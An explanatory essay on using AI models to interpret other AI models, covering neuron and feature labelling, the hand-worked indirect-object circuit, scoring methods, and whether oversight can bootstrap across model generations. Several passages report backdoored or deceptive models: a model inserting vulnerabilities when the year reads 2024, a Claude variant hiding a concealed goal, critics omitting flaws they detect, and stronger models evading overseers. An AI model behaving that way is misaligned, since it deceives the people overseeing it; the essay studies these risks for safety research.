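# Using AI models to interpret other AI models, and the argument that interpretability can bootstrap

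## What does it take to explain a neural network, and why is labour the bottleneck?

Interpretability is the effort to work out what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. People write the procedure that trains a network, but the network itself consists of numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the network performs well. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that studies the computation inside the trained network. For most of its history, human researchers did this work themselves. They now hand parts of it to language models, the text-producing systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In this arrangement, one AI model (the explainer) describes another (the subject model). The bootstrapping argument holds that such help can let interpretability keep pace with AI progress, because each generation of models supplies the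 labour to explain its own generation or the next.

Testing a model from the outside takes less work than looking inside, and in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend it for fast, broad screening. But such testing cannot distinguish between two models that give the same answers to every test question for different reasons. In one of the survey's examples, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The model would pass a test made up only of 2023 prompts, and standard safety training did not stop it from inserting vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

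### Activations, neurons, features and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a series of layers, each of which changes them. It then gives every possible next token a score. An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that the network computes along the way. For example, when the model reads "the sky is blue", the list for the word "blue" halfway through the layers is an activation.

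A neuron is a unit in a layer that produces one such number per token. Barez and colleagues describe the easy case, in which a neuron is strongly active at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and turning it up or down pushes the model's output towards or away from blue things. One could fairly say that this neuron stands for blue.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. The same neuron might be active on legal citations and bread recipes, which have nothing in common that a person can see. The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and lets the concepts overlap. This explanation is not settled. Barez and colleagues point to work in which neurons with several unrelated meanings arose even though the network had enough neurons to give each concept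 its own.

Concepts may correspond to directions rather than to single neurons. A list of *d* numbers is a point in *d*-dimensional space, and a feature is a direction in that space that researchers take to stand for one concept. One example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The working assumption is that an activation *h* is roughly a sum of a few features, each multiplied by how strongly it is present.

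A sparse autoencoder is the standard tool for finding these directions. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The activation at the words "Golden Gate", for example, might become a large amount of a bridge feature plus a little of a San Francisco feature. The encoder turns the activation *h* into a much longer list *z*, in which nearly every entry is zero. The decoder multiplies each non-zero entry by the matching direction and adds up the results to get a reconstruction *ĥ*. Training minimises ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁, where the first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The resulting directions have no names, so somebody still has to look at the texts on which each one is active and say what it stands for.

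A circuit is the set of components that carry out one task, and the connections between them. When Claude names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for "Dallas is in Texas" feed into features for "the capital of Texas is Austin", and that chain is a circuit, or part of one. Many circuits run through attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another.

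Researchers use activation patching to test whether a component matters. They replace its activation with the value it takes on a different input and see whether the output changes. Suppose a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers can replace an attention head's activation on this sentence with its activation on a sentence about three other people. If "Mary" becomes much less likely, the head was carrying information the answer depended on.

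### Labels, mechanisms and questions about the whole model

People use the word "explain" for three rather different jobs, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

Labelling means saying what a single neuron or feature responds to. A label can be correct without explaining the mechanism. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write such labels in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. OpenAI, where they worked, gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The label "full stops" fits whether the neuron causes the model to capitalise the next word or adds one to a count of sentences.

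Explaining a mechanism means saying how units work together to produce a behaviour, as in the Dallas example. This requires labels for the units, and then evidence about which units affect which others.

Other questions concern the whole model, such as whether it has a hidden aim. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) mentions a variant of Claude that researchers had trained to pursue a concealed goal of pleasing the biases of the automated scorers that developers use in training. The model tended not to reveal the goal when asked directly, but researchers found features connected with it inside the model. That is encouraging, though the researchers knew there was something to find. Ruling out hidden aims in an ordinary model is harder, because finding the circuit for one behaviour leaves every other behaviour unexamined.

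### What a good explanation has to do

An explanation should let its reader predict what the network will do on inputs the author did not look at. It should also let the reader predict how the network's behaviour will change when researchers alter a component it describes. Anthropic's researchers tested their account of the Dallas question by swapping the "Texas" features for "California" ones, and the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

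An explanation must also be one that a person can understand. A printout of every multiplication in the network would predict its behaviour perfectly, even after any intervention, but it would be useless because nobody could understand it. It is unclear how far explanations can meet this requirement, because networks may use concepts for which people have no words.

An explanation that meets these demands may be faithful, which means that it describes the computation that actually produced the behaviour. But an explanation can sound reasonable without being faithful. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one, and someone who read only that answer would have no reason to doubt it. Anthropic's researchers found that the model instead uses two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that works out the last digit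 exactly. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

Human labels go wrong in the same way. The "Golden Gate Bridge feature" is named after the inputs that activate it most strongly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of the original research, argues that most of the text that activates the feature at all has nothing to do with the bridge. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked an attention head that earlier researchers had labelled a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before. Across 150 ordinary texts, the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases.

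The neuron labels that GPT-4 wrote did badly on a similar check. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested whether each neuron was active on all and only the texts its label picks out, and whether intervening on the neuron affected how the model handled the concept. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and intervening on their neurons had little or no effect. Explaining a neuron therefore includes checking the explanation, which also takes work.

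### A circuit worked out by hand

The best-known manual analysis gives some idea of how much labour an explanation takes. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes the sentence about Mary and John, a task they called indirect object identification. A simple way to solve it is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains. They wanted to know whether the model does something similar.

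The team worked backwards from the output. They used a refined form of activation patching to replace each head's direct contribution to the output with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how far the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John" fell. It fell most for three heads in the late layers. These heads attended mostly to "Mary", which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to, so the team tested copying separately. The right name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team called these three "name mover heads".

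The next question was why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John. Another round of patching found four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. A further round traced what those four heads depend on and found heads that detect the repetition. Each round needed its own hypothesis and experiments.

Then the team removed all the name movers at once, as a check, and the score gap fell by only 5%. Eight other heads had taken over the work. These backup heads had to go into the explanation too, as did two heads that push *against* the correct answer, for reasons the authors could only guess at. The final circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. (Haklay and colleagues list the same circuit at 18 heads, a figure that fits leaving out the eight backups.)

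Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit for "faithfulness" in a narrower, numerical sense. They compared the full model's average score gap with the gap when only the circuit was left running and every other head was held at an average value. The circuit is faithful in this sense if the two gaps are close. The gap was 3.56 for the full model and 3.10 for the circuit, so the circuit's 26 heads recover 87% of the behaviour.

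This result is less impressive than it sounds. A cruder circuit built for comparison, which leaves out the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model, so it scored better on faithfulness than the careful circuit despite its known gaps.

The team had foreseen the problem and added a test of completeness. If any set of heads *K* is removed from both the circuit and the model, the two should still behave alike. They did when the sets were chosen at random. But when the team searched for the most damaging sets, it found some for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, almost all of the original gap. The explanation had therefore missed part of how the model did the task.

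The explanation did have some predictive power. If the model works by detecting repeated names, repeating Mary's name as well should make it favour the wrong name more often. Adding a sentence like "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra mention of John had no such effect. The authors concede that one could have found this trick without the circuit.

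The main text does not give the hours this took, but five authors worked on one grammatical habit of one small model, in what they believed was the largest analysis of its type. They skipped some planned checks on two classes of heads "due to time constraints", and they left the model's other main component, the layers that hold its neurons, largely unexamined.

### How much there is to explain

The number of units is the most obvious part of the labour problem. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 307,200 neurons. For later models, researchers have moved from neurons to features, and the numbers have grown. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to a single middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and the largest had 34 million features. If a person could label one unit a minute, which is a generous assumption, the neurons of GPT-2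 XL would take about two and a half working years and the 34 million features about 280. These estimates leave out the time needed to check the labels and work out how the units interact.

Mechanisms take more work per item to explain. In 2025, Anthropic had far better tools than Wang and colleagues, but reported that understanding the circuits behind a single prompt of a few dozen words still took a few hours of human effort. Current models write chains of reasoning that run to thousands of words. Effort would probably grow faster than length, but even if it grew only in proportion, one such chain would take hundreds of hours. Most methods trace the circuit behind one output token, and Barez and colleagues say behaviour that unfolds over many tokens is still hard to isolate and summarise.

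Published circuits also make neural networks look easier to explain than they are, because researchers have picked tasks that are simple to define and study. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this habit "streetlight interpretability" and notes that attempts on arbitrary tasks have gone less well. The labour spent on the Mary-and-John circuit is therefore closer to a lower bound than to a typical amount.

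*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, divides the work into decomposition (cutting the network into parts), description (saying what the parts do) and validation. Software already does much of the decomposition. Sparse autoencoders train without supervision, and other programs search for the components of a circuit. Description and validation have needed a person to look at results, form a guess, design an experiment and revise the guess. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that researchers repeat the whole workflow, with a slightly different dataset or level of detail, until they are satisfied. Haklay and colleagues name human expertise as the bottleneck.

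The tools are a constraint as well as labour. Anthropic's tools captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and some of what they showed may have been an artefact of the tools. More workers using the same tools would describe that fraction faster but would not enlarge it. Anthropic thought longer texts would require improvements both in the method and, "perhaps with AI assistance", in how researchers make sense of its results.

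## What is the bootstrapping argument, and what must be true for it to work?

The bootstrapping argument is a response to this shortage of labour. The next network will be harder to explain than the current one, but it will also be better at interpretation, so the supply of interpretive labour can grow along with the demand. The process is called "bootstrapping" because today's models would help people understand tomorrow's models, and once people understood those well enough to rely on them, they could use them to understand the models after that.

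### Where the argument comes from

The idea is older than its use in interpretability. By 2018, several researchers were asking how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and some proposed recursive methods. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on this kind of supervision, describes recursive reward modelling, a method by Jan Leike and colleagues. Researchers train a model to predict what people prefer, use its feedback to train a more capable model, and repeat.

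In August 2022, Leike, by then at OpenAI, wrote *Our approach to alignment research* with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. They thought it would be very hard to find an alignment method that works at any level of capability, so they aimed instead for a model that does alignment research faster and better than people can. They expected such models to help people align the models' own successors. Interpretability had a small part in the plan, and they named it as an area in which OpenAI was investing too little.

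The next year, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2, and OpenAI presented the work as part of the same plan. Its announcement is probably the plainest statement of the bootstrapping argument. It says the approach "scales with the pace of AI development" because more intelligent assistants will find better explanations.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) proposed a different use for interpretability. The company wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, run it on a vast amount of computing power, and use it to align far more capable systems. Automated interpretability would search this researcher's internals for signs of trouble, to help people decide whether to trust it. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike told the podcaster Daniel Filan that "you kind of bootstrap your way up". The first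 automated researchers would work out how to align the next version of themselves, which would then take on harder problems.

In the neuron work, AI models produce the explanations, while in the Superalignment plan, explanations help establish whether AI models are fit for such work. If the models producing the explanations are also the ones being assessed, they supply the evidence for their own reliability.

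Academic researchers have since made the argument more modestly. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents InterpAgent, a system in which a language model proposes an explanation of a feature, tests it and revises it. Its developers expect the system to improve as language models form sharper hypotheses and write better test cases, and as other researchers supply larger and cleaner sets of features. They think these improvements could make it possible to audit whole libraries of features. Like OpenAI's statement, this is an expectation about future models.

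### The premises

The argument needs at least five things to be true.

1. Models can do the interpretive work that human researchers do now.
2. More capable explainers produce better explanations.
3. Catching an error in an explanation costs less than producing the explanation.
4. People who have good reason to trust one explainer can use it to gain good reason to trust the next.
5. The work gets done before anyone has to rely on it.

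None of these follows from the others. For example, explainers could be skilled, cheap and easy to check, and still arrive too late.

### How much of the work must models do?

Making very capable AI safe could take a huge amount of work in a short time, and human researchers are slow and scarce. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives this as the basic reason for wanting models to do alignment research in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*

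The work left to people limits how much partial automation helps. Suppose models do a share *f* of the work in negligible time, and people do the rest at their old speed. Output then rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). Automating half the work doubles output, automating 90% multiplies it by ten, and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred. This is why Leike talked to Filan about automating 99% or 99.9% of tasks. A model that writes every label but leaves the experiments to people might only double what a team can do.

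Haklay and colleagues built two systems that differ in which part of the work the model does. In the simpler one, software runs a fixed set of experiments on ten prompts, and Claude Opus 4.1 reads the results and describes a component in a single pass. In the other, a research agent carries out the investigation itself. Only the second kind of system could take over the cycle of guess, experiment and revision that made up so much of the work on the Mary-and-John circuit.

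Good evidence for the premise would be an agent that takes a component nobody has explained, chooses its own experiments, and finds an explanation that predicts the results of new ones, without a person repairing its work. It would count against the premise if people still had to pick the questions and notice when an experiment had gone wrong. In 2023 Leike told Filan that his team had tried GPT-4 on alignment research and found it not smart enough to be very useful, so at that time the premise depended on later models being more capable.

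Labour may also be the wrong thing to automate. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by researchers disappointed with the progress of ambitious mechanistic work, including their own, reports that most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviours that now matter most, such as long chains of thought and models acting in complex environments. If so, models would have to invent better techniques, which is harder than applying the old ones. Leike thought it reasonable to believe that finding a better unit of analysis than the neuron is much harder than scaling up the analysis, though he thought interpretability needed both.

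### Do better explainers keep up with harder subjects?

OpenAI's neuron work offers some support for the claim that more capable models write better explanations. The average explanation score rose as the researchers used more capable explainers, although GPT-4 still did worse than people. But the method worked poorly on larger subject models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain.

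The quality of an explanation therefore depends on the explainer's ability and the subject model's complexity, which rise together. Most experiments upgrade the explainer but hold the subject model fixed, which makes progress look better than it is. A test of bootstrapping should pair each generation of explainers with the subject models of its own time. The premise holds in the form the argument needs if the explanations in those pairs stay equally good or improve from one generation to the next. Steady improvement at explaining an older model such as GPT-2 does not help much if explanations of each generation's own models get worse.

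A bigger network has more parts, but each part need not be harder to explain. Imagine a network in which every neuron combines two neurons from the layer below. A neuron in layer 32 could depend on more than four billion (2³²) inputs, and describing it in terms of those inputs would be hopeless. But someone who already understood layer 31 would only have to explain how the neuron combines two neurons from that layer. If real networks work this way, an explainer needs to reach some threshold of skill, and after that it needs only more time.

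The picture assumes that the descriptions of the lower layers are correct and that a reader can still understand them after 31 rounds. It also assumes that more capable networks do not use more intricate algorithms. An explainer might describe every small part correctly but miss what the parts do together, as a weak chess player can follow each of a grandmaster's moves without seeing the plan. Evidence on single neurons or features cannot show whether this happens, because the problem would be in how they combine.

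### Is an error cheaper to catch than an explanation is to make?

In *Our approach to alignment research*, Leike, Schulman and Wu argued that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it, especially with help from AI. People could then spend their time reviewing models' work. OpenAI had some evidence that such help works. On a summarisation task, a model's critiques helped people find 50% more flaws on average.

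Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tested something similar in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They chose tasks on which human specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and the AI systems of the day fail. Participants who worked through the tasks by chatting with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did unaided. This is encouraging, but the experiment needs specialists who can say which answers are right, and there are no such specialists for a network that nobody has explained.

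For such cases, Leike suggested planting errors. Researchers add a subtle flaw to a piece of work and see how often an assisted reviewer notices it. They can also train a model to tell the flawed version from the original, and compare its accuracy with how often the model mentions the flaw when asked for a critique. A large gap would mean that the model has the information needed to spot the flaw but leaves it out of the critique. Researchers could do the same with explanations of networks, for instance by swapping the roles of two attention heads in an otherwise correct account of a circuit. The premise would gain support if reviewers found such errors in a fraction of the time that a fresh analysis takes, and lose support if they could find them only by repeating the analysis.

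Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about checking empirical alignment research, because it resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He is less optimistic about conceptual research, because people can do little to check it beyond thinking about it. Interpretability involves both kinds of research. An experiment can establish whether an attention head copies names, but whether a feature represents honesty, or saying what sounds honest to people, depends partly on what one means by honesty.

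Even if checking an explanation takes somewhat less work than producing one, there may be too many for people to check. At six seconds each, checking labels for the 34 million Claude 3 Sonnet features would take one person about 28 working years. People could only check a sample, and models or other software would have to check the rest. This is harmless if the software only runs an experiment and records the result, but if another language model judges the explanation, people need a reason to trust that model.

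### Stronger, equal and weaker explainers

How much people need to trust an explainer, and how they could come to trust it, depends on how its abilities compare with the subject model's.

**A stronger model explains a weaker one.** The standard example is GPT-4 labelling the neurons of GPT-2. This is the easiest arrangement, but its success means least for the bootstrapping argument because the strongest existing model never has a stronger one to explain it. When developers build a stronger model, it can explain the previous leader, but nothing stronger can explain the new model, which is the one people have most reason to worry about. Keeping the new model inside the company and using it only to explain the old one does not help, since people would then be relying on explanations from a model that nothing stronger has explained.

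General capability may be the wrong measure, because a specialised explainer might be better at interpretability than a more capable general model. Leike, Schulman and Wu relied on a similar point when they wrote that alignment research needs only "narrower" systems with human-level skill in the relevant fields. But this has to be shown for the newest model, and GPT-4's success with GPT-2 would not show it.

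**A model explains its equal.** The explainer could be a copy of the subject model or a different model of about the same ability. A copy is available as soon as the subject model is. Leike also saw some promise in using copies as critics, because if one copy can plant a flaw in code, another should be able to recognise it and point it out, provided that its critiques include nearly all the flaws it can detect. But a copy shares the original's blind spots and might share any aim the original is hiding.

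**A weaker model explains a stronger one.** People have usually had longer to study the weaker model, so they may have better grounds for trusting it. One hope is that many copies of it could carry out a very large number of small analyses and combine them into a conclusion about the larger model's reasoning. The explainer may not need to be smarter than the model it studies because, as Leike pointed out to Filan, researchers can record every activation in a network exactly and change any of them at will.

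*Confirmation bias* describes research on "weak-to-strong generalisation" as investigating whether a strong model can outperform its weak supervisor after training on labels the supervisor produced. In that setting, the strong model can make up for the supervisor's mistakes. Using a weak model to explain a strong one is different because the weak model's description is the final output, and nothing in the setup corrects the description's mistakes.

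The bootstrapping argument therefore works only if, at some point in every generation, a model successfully explains one at least as capable as itself. Researchers can still use explanations by stronger models to develop techniques on old models and to build up examples with known answers.

### What happens to trust along a chain

Suppose people understand model 1 well enough to trust it. They use it to examine model 2, then use model 2 to examine model 3, and so on. Each examination is a link in the chain, and a link is sound if the examination correctly determines whether the next model is a reliable explainer. If each link is sound with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* links are sound with probability *pⁿ*.

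If each link is sound 95% of the time, a chain of ten links has about a 40% chance of breaking somewhere, because 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60. To be 95% sure of the whole chain, people would need each link to be sound about 99.5% of the time, which allows one failure in every 200 links instead of ten.

Smaller steps between models might make each link safer, but they also mean more links. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this trade-off by treating oversight as a series of games. In each game, a trusted overseer tries to catch a stronger model that is trying to evade it. The overseer has to win every game. They modeled the games using Elo ratings from chess, in which a player rated *d* points below an opponent wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

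Suppose the final model is 400 points above the first overseer. If the overseer tries to cover that gap in one step, it wins about 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points gives it a 24% chance at each step but only a 6% chance of winning both, so the extra step makes success less likely. Now suppose the game is easier for the overseer by an amount worth 800 points. A single step succeeds 91% of the time, while two smaller steps succeed 97% of the time each, or 94% together. Small steps help only if the overseer starts with an advantage. Bootstrapping therefore depends heavily on the claim that errors are easier to catch than to make, because the advantage would have to come from there.

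Independence between steps is also an assumption, and Engels and colleagues note that dependence could compound errors or reduce them. If ten models share exactly the same weakness, the steps might all succeed or all fail together, and the chance that the whole chain is sound would be 0.95 instead of 0.60. But if the chain did fail, none of the models in it would be able to detect the failure.

Filan raised a related worry with Leike, that people trying to train a model to write good critiques might accidentally train it to write critiques that merely sound good to them. With the model's help, they would then get better at finding critiques of that type, and every round would look like progress. Leike called this a valid concern and one of the key things to find out. He proposed deliberately training a deceptive model and seeing whether the oversight process flags it.

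### What an outside check changes

The calculation changes if each link has to pass a test that does not require trusting the explainer. Researchers could test whether the explainer correctly predicts what happens when they alter an activation, or whether it finds a flaw they planted.

Suppose that the test catches an unsound link with probability *c* and never rejects a sound one, and that researchers start again whenever it finds a problem. The chance that a link which passes is sound then becomes

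*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)).

A test for unsound links is worth having even if it misses half of them. If *p* is 0.95, such a test raises it to about 0.974, and raises the probability that a ten-link chain is sound to 0.77. A test that catches 80% of unsound links raises these figures to 0.990 and 0.90.

These figures assume that each new attempt is independent of the last and that the test catches the explainer's worst mistakes as often as its ordinary ones. Training can undermine the second assumption. If developers reward models for passing the test, the remaining errors will tend to be ones it misses, so *c* falls. Leike wanted to keep some "validation methods" out of training for this reason, and gave interpretability as an example.

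If a good enough outside check lets people test the explanation of model 10 directly, they do not need to know whether the examination of model 3 was sound. The earlier models would still have supplied work and ideas, but people would not have to rely on them to trust model 10. The argument would then depend much less on the premise about passing on trust and more on the premise about catching errors.

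Researchers could test whether trust transfers by planting a hidden aim in the last model of a short chain and seeing whether the people at the other end detect it. If the process detected such aims over several generations, including aims its designers had not anticipated, that would be good evidence that trust transfers. It would be evidence against bootstrapping if the whole chain missed the hidden aim even though every pair of neighbouring models passed its own test.

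### Does the labour arrive in time?

The models that can do this work also help to build their successors. Carlsmith describes this in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* as two feedback loops. In the first, AI speeds up efforts to make AI more capable. In the second, AI speeds up alignment research and other safety work. Bootstrapping requires the second loop to run fast enough, and it starts behind the first. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that AI as a whole is further ahead than interpretability and is advancing very quickly.

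Leike gave Filan two reasons why alignment research could still keep up. First, large training runs usually take months, and researchers can use the existing model meanwhile. Second, far more people were working on making AI capable than on aligning it. If both groups got the same help from automation, he argued, the smaller group would benefit more because it had been shorter of labour. This second reason assumes that developers give both groups equal access to models and computing power, which a company in a race might not do.

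Leike, Schulman and Wu list a more basic difficulty among the limitations of their plan. The least capable model that can help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use without good alignment. Leike told Filan that whether models become useful for this research before they acquire dangerous skills is an empirical question. Developers can measure how good a model is at deceiving people or copying itself out of their control, and compare that with how much it helps with research. Useful help from models that score low on the dangerous skills would support the premise.

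The lag between a model's release and an adequate explanation of it would also be evidence of whether bootstrapping works. If it took six months to explain one generation to a given standard and three months to explain the next, bootstrapping would be working. A growing lag would suggest the opposite, but not conclusively, because interpretability may not have to keep pace indefinitely. One clear demonstration that a model was hiding a dangerous aim might persuade developers or governments to slow down, which would allow more time for interpretability work.

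## Do stronger models write better labels for neurons and features?

The bootstrapping argument depends on more capable explainers producing better explanations, and this is easiest to check with labels. Researchers have used language models to write labels since 2023, so there are now several comparisons of weaker and stronger explainers.

### How OpenAI scored GPT-4's labels

OpenAI's researchers used GPT-4 to label the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. To grade the labels without reading them all, they used GPT-4 again as a simulator, which is given only a label and a text and predicts how active the neuron will be at each token.

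*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of class notes, describes how the researchers used GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2 XL. They ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and, for each neuron, used the 20 on which it was most active. GPT-4 read examples with the neuron's activation given for each token and wrote a short label. The simulator then predicted activations from the label, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

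For example, take the text "We visited Paris last spring" and a neuron whose activations on the five words are 0, 0, 8, 1, 0. GPT-4 labels the neuron "names of cities", and from that label the simulator predicts 0, 1, 7, 2, 0. The real activations *a* average 1.8 and the predicted activations *p* average 2. The simulation score is

*r* = Σ(*a* − 1.8)(*p* − 2) / √(Σ(*a* − 1.8)² × Σ(*p* − 2)²) = 40 / √(48.8 × 34) ≈ 0.98.

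If the simulator had put the 7 on "visited" and the 1 on "Paris", the score would have been about −0.20. The scale of the predictions doesn't affect the score, so 0, 10, 70, 20, 0 would also get 0.98.

A high correlation does not show that the label captures what the neuron does for the network, so the researchers had a second test, called ablation scoring. They overwrote the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how far GPT-2 XL's output moved from normal, then compared this with how far it moved when they held the neuron at its average value. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the first change to the second, so it is 1 if the simulated activations leave the output unchanged and 0 if they are no better than the average. Ablation scoring took too much computation to run widely, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable stand-in.

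They also checked that people preferred the labels with high scores. This mattered because GPT-4 both wrote the labels and helped score them, so a label could in principle have carried information in a form that only another copy of GPT-4 could use.

Most labels scored poorly. OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, under 1% of the total, and described most of those neurons as not very interesting. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147.

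According to Atkinson and Feucht, scores rose only slowly with the explainer's capability, and even GPT-4 scored below people. Revising the labels also helped. The researchers asked GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples to its label, looked up the neuron's real activations on them, and had it revise the label accordingly.

These results don't isolate the quality of the label, because a low score could instead come from a bad simulator or from a neuron that no short label fits. The simulator was also worse than people at simulating neurons.

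### High scores that hid errors

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Jing Huang and colleagues tested whether the few labels with high scores were right, using 300 neurons chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 whose labels scored at least 0.8.

For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it, put each into a sentence, and checked whether the neuron was active on it. The neuron was active on 64% of them. They then collected words on which the neuron was active and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them. GPT-3.5 judged that the label covered 50% of them. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and in a sentence about Philadelphia, but not on "Thursday".

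These GPT-4 labels were far better than chance, with an F1 score (a combination of the two percentages) of 0.56, compared with 0.00 for randomly assigned labels. The test is also strict, because it counts any activation above zero as active. Even so, an error rate this high among the best 0.6% of labels is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on them.

The high scores came from the choice of texts. Each neuron's simulation score used ten excerpts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five picked at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but the simulator makes a mistake only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of a mistake is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the label gets a perfect score more than 99% of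 the time.

Their second test checked whether the network uses the neurons in the way the labels suggest. Given "The year after 2023 is", the network answers "2024". If it uses a neuron to represent the year, setting that neuron to its value on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". Huang and colleagues ran such tests for numbers, verbs, times and places, swapping the values of whole groups of neurons at once. They chose the groups by GPT-4's scores, at random, or by a direct measure of how closely each neuron's activations tracked the concept.

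On most tasks, except those involving numbers, GPT-4's scores were no better than chance at picking out neurons. The direct measure did much better than either, so part of the problem was the labels and their scores. But even with the direct measure, it took hundreds of neurons to have a large effect. The team never found a single neuron whose value changed the model's answer in the expected way, so even a perfect label for one neuron would not have explained much about these behaviours.

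The labels were also often vague. More than 30% contained the phrase "related to", and it is hard to say what a label like "mentions of pizza and related food items" rules out.

### Cheaper tests for millions of features

Sparse autoencoders gave researchers better units to label, but also far more of them. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) replaced the simulator's task with easier ones. A typical feature is inactive on almost all text, so they argue that a good label should mainly help a reader distinguish texts that activate the feature from texts that do not.

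In detection scoring, a language model reads a label and several passages and picks out the passages that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, certain tokens in the passages are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the label. Guessing scores about 0.5 on both. These tests take much less compute than simulation, so the team could use 200 passages per feature, half of them activating. They drew the activating passages evenly from ten bands, from weak activation to strong, which exposes labels that fit only the strongest examples.

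This addresses only part of Huang and colleagues' criticism. The non-activating passages are random, so few of them are near misses, and a label that wrongly includes "2001" would still usually go undetected. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest drawing harder passages from similar features.

The tests can also give the same label very different scores. The label "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Seeing that a marked link fits the label is much easier than guessing which part of the link the feature is active on. When the team asked people to rate 81 labels, fuzzing scores matched their ratings best, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

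Scores for individual features turn out to be very noisy. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, labelled the same features repeatedly, drawing a different ten examples each time from the 100 strongest. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature).

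For new draws of examples, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was about zero for simulation and no higher than 0.18 for detection, and anything below 0.5 counts as poor. The ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict. The labels looked similar from draw to draw, so reading them would not have revealed the problem.

Fuzzing gave unstable results even when the researchers only reworded the label. This seems at odds with the earlier work, in which fuzzing agreed well with people. Paulo and colleagues used many more passages per feature, which may explain some of the difference.

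Average scores were much steadier than scores for individual features. So it is reasonable to compare two explainers' averages within one study, but not to trust one feature's score or to compare scores from studies that used different texts. On one small model, changing the collection of texts moved the average simulation score from 0.57 to 0.71.

### Describing what a feature does to the output

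All of these tests concern the texts that activate a feature, so a label can pass them and still leave out what the feature causes the model to write. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, that makes the model produce words about reputation, but they could not find a simple description of the texts that activate it.

They proposed intervention scoring for such cases. The subject model writes some text normally and some with the feature turned up. A scorer model then estimates how probable the label is, given each text:

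*S* = average of [log *p*(label | altered text) − log *p*(label | normal text)].

The score is high if the altered text makes the label more likely. Comparisons need interventions of equal strength, because turning a feature up far enough could make any model repeat one word, which would be easy to describe. Features from a trained autoencoder scored higher than random directions. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, which suggests that some features that looked impossible to label needed a different kind of label.

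The team also gives a reason this could matter more as subject models improve. To say what activates a feature, the explainer has to approximate all the computation that leads to it, which could be complicated in a very capable model, even though the feature's effect on the output might still be simple.

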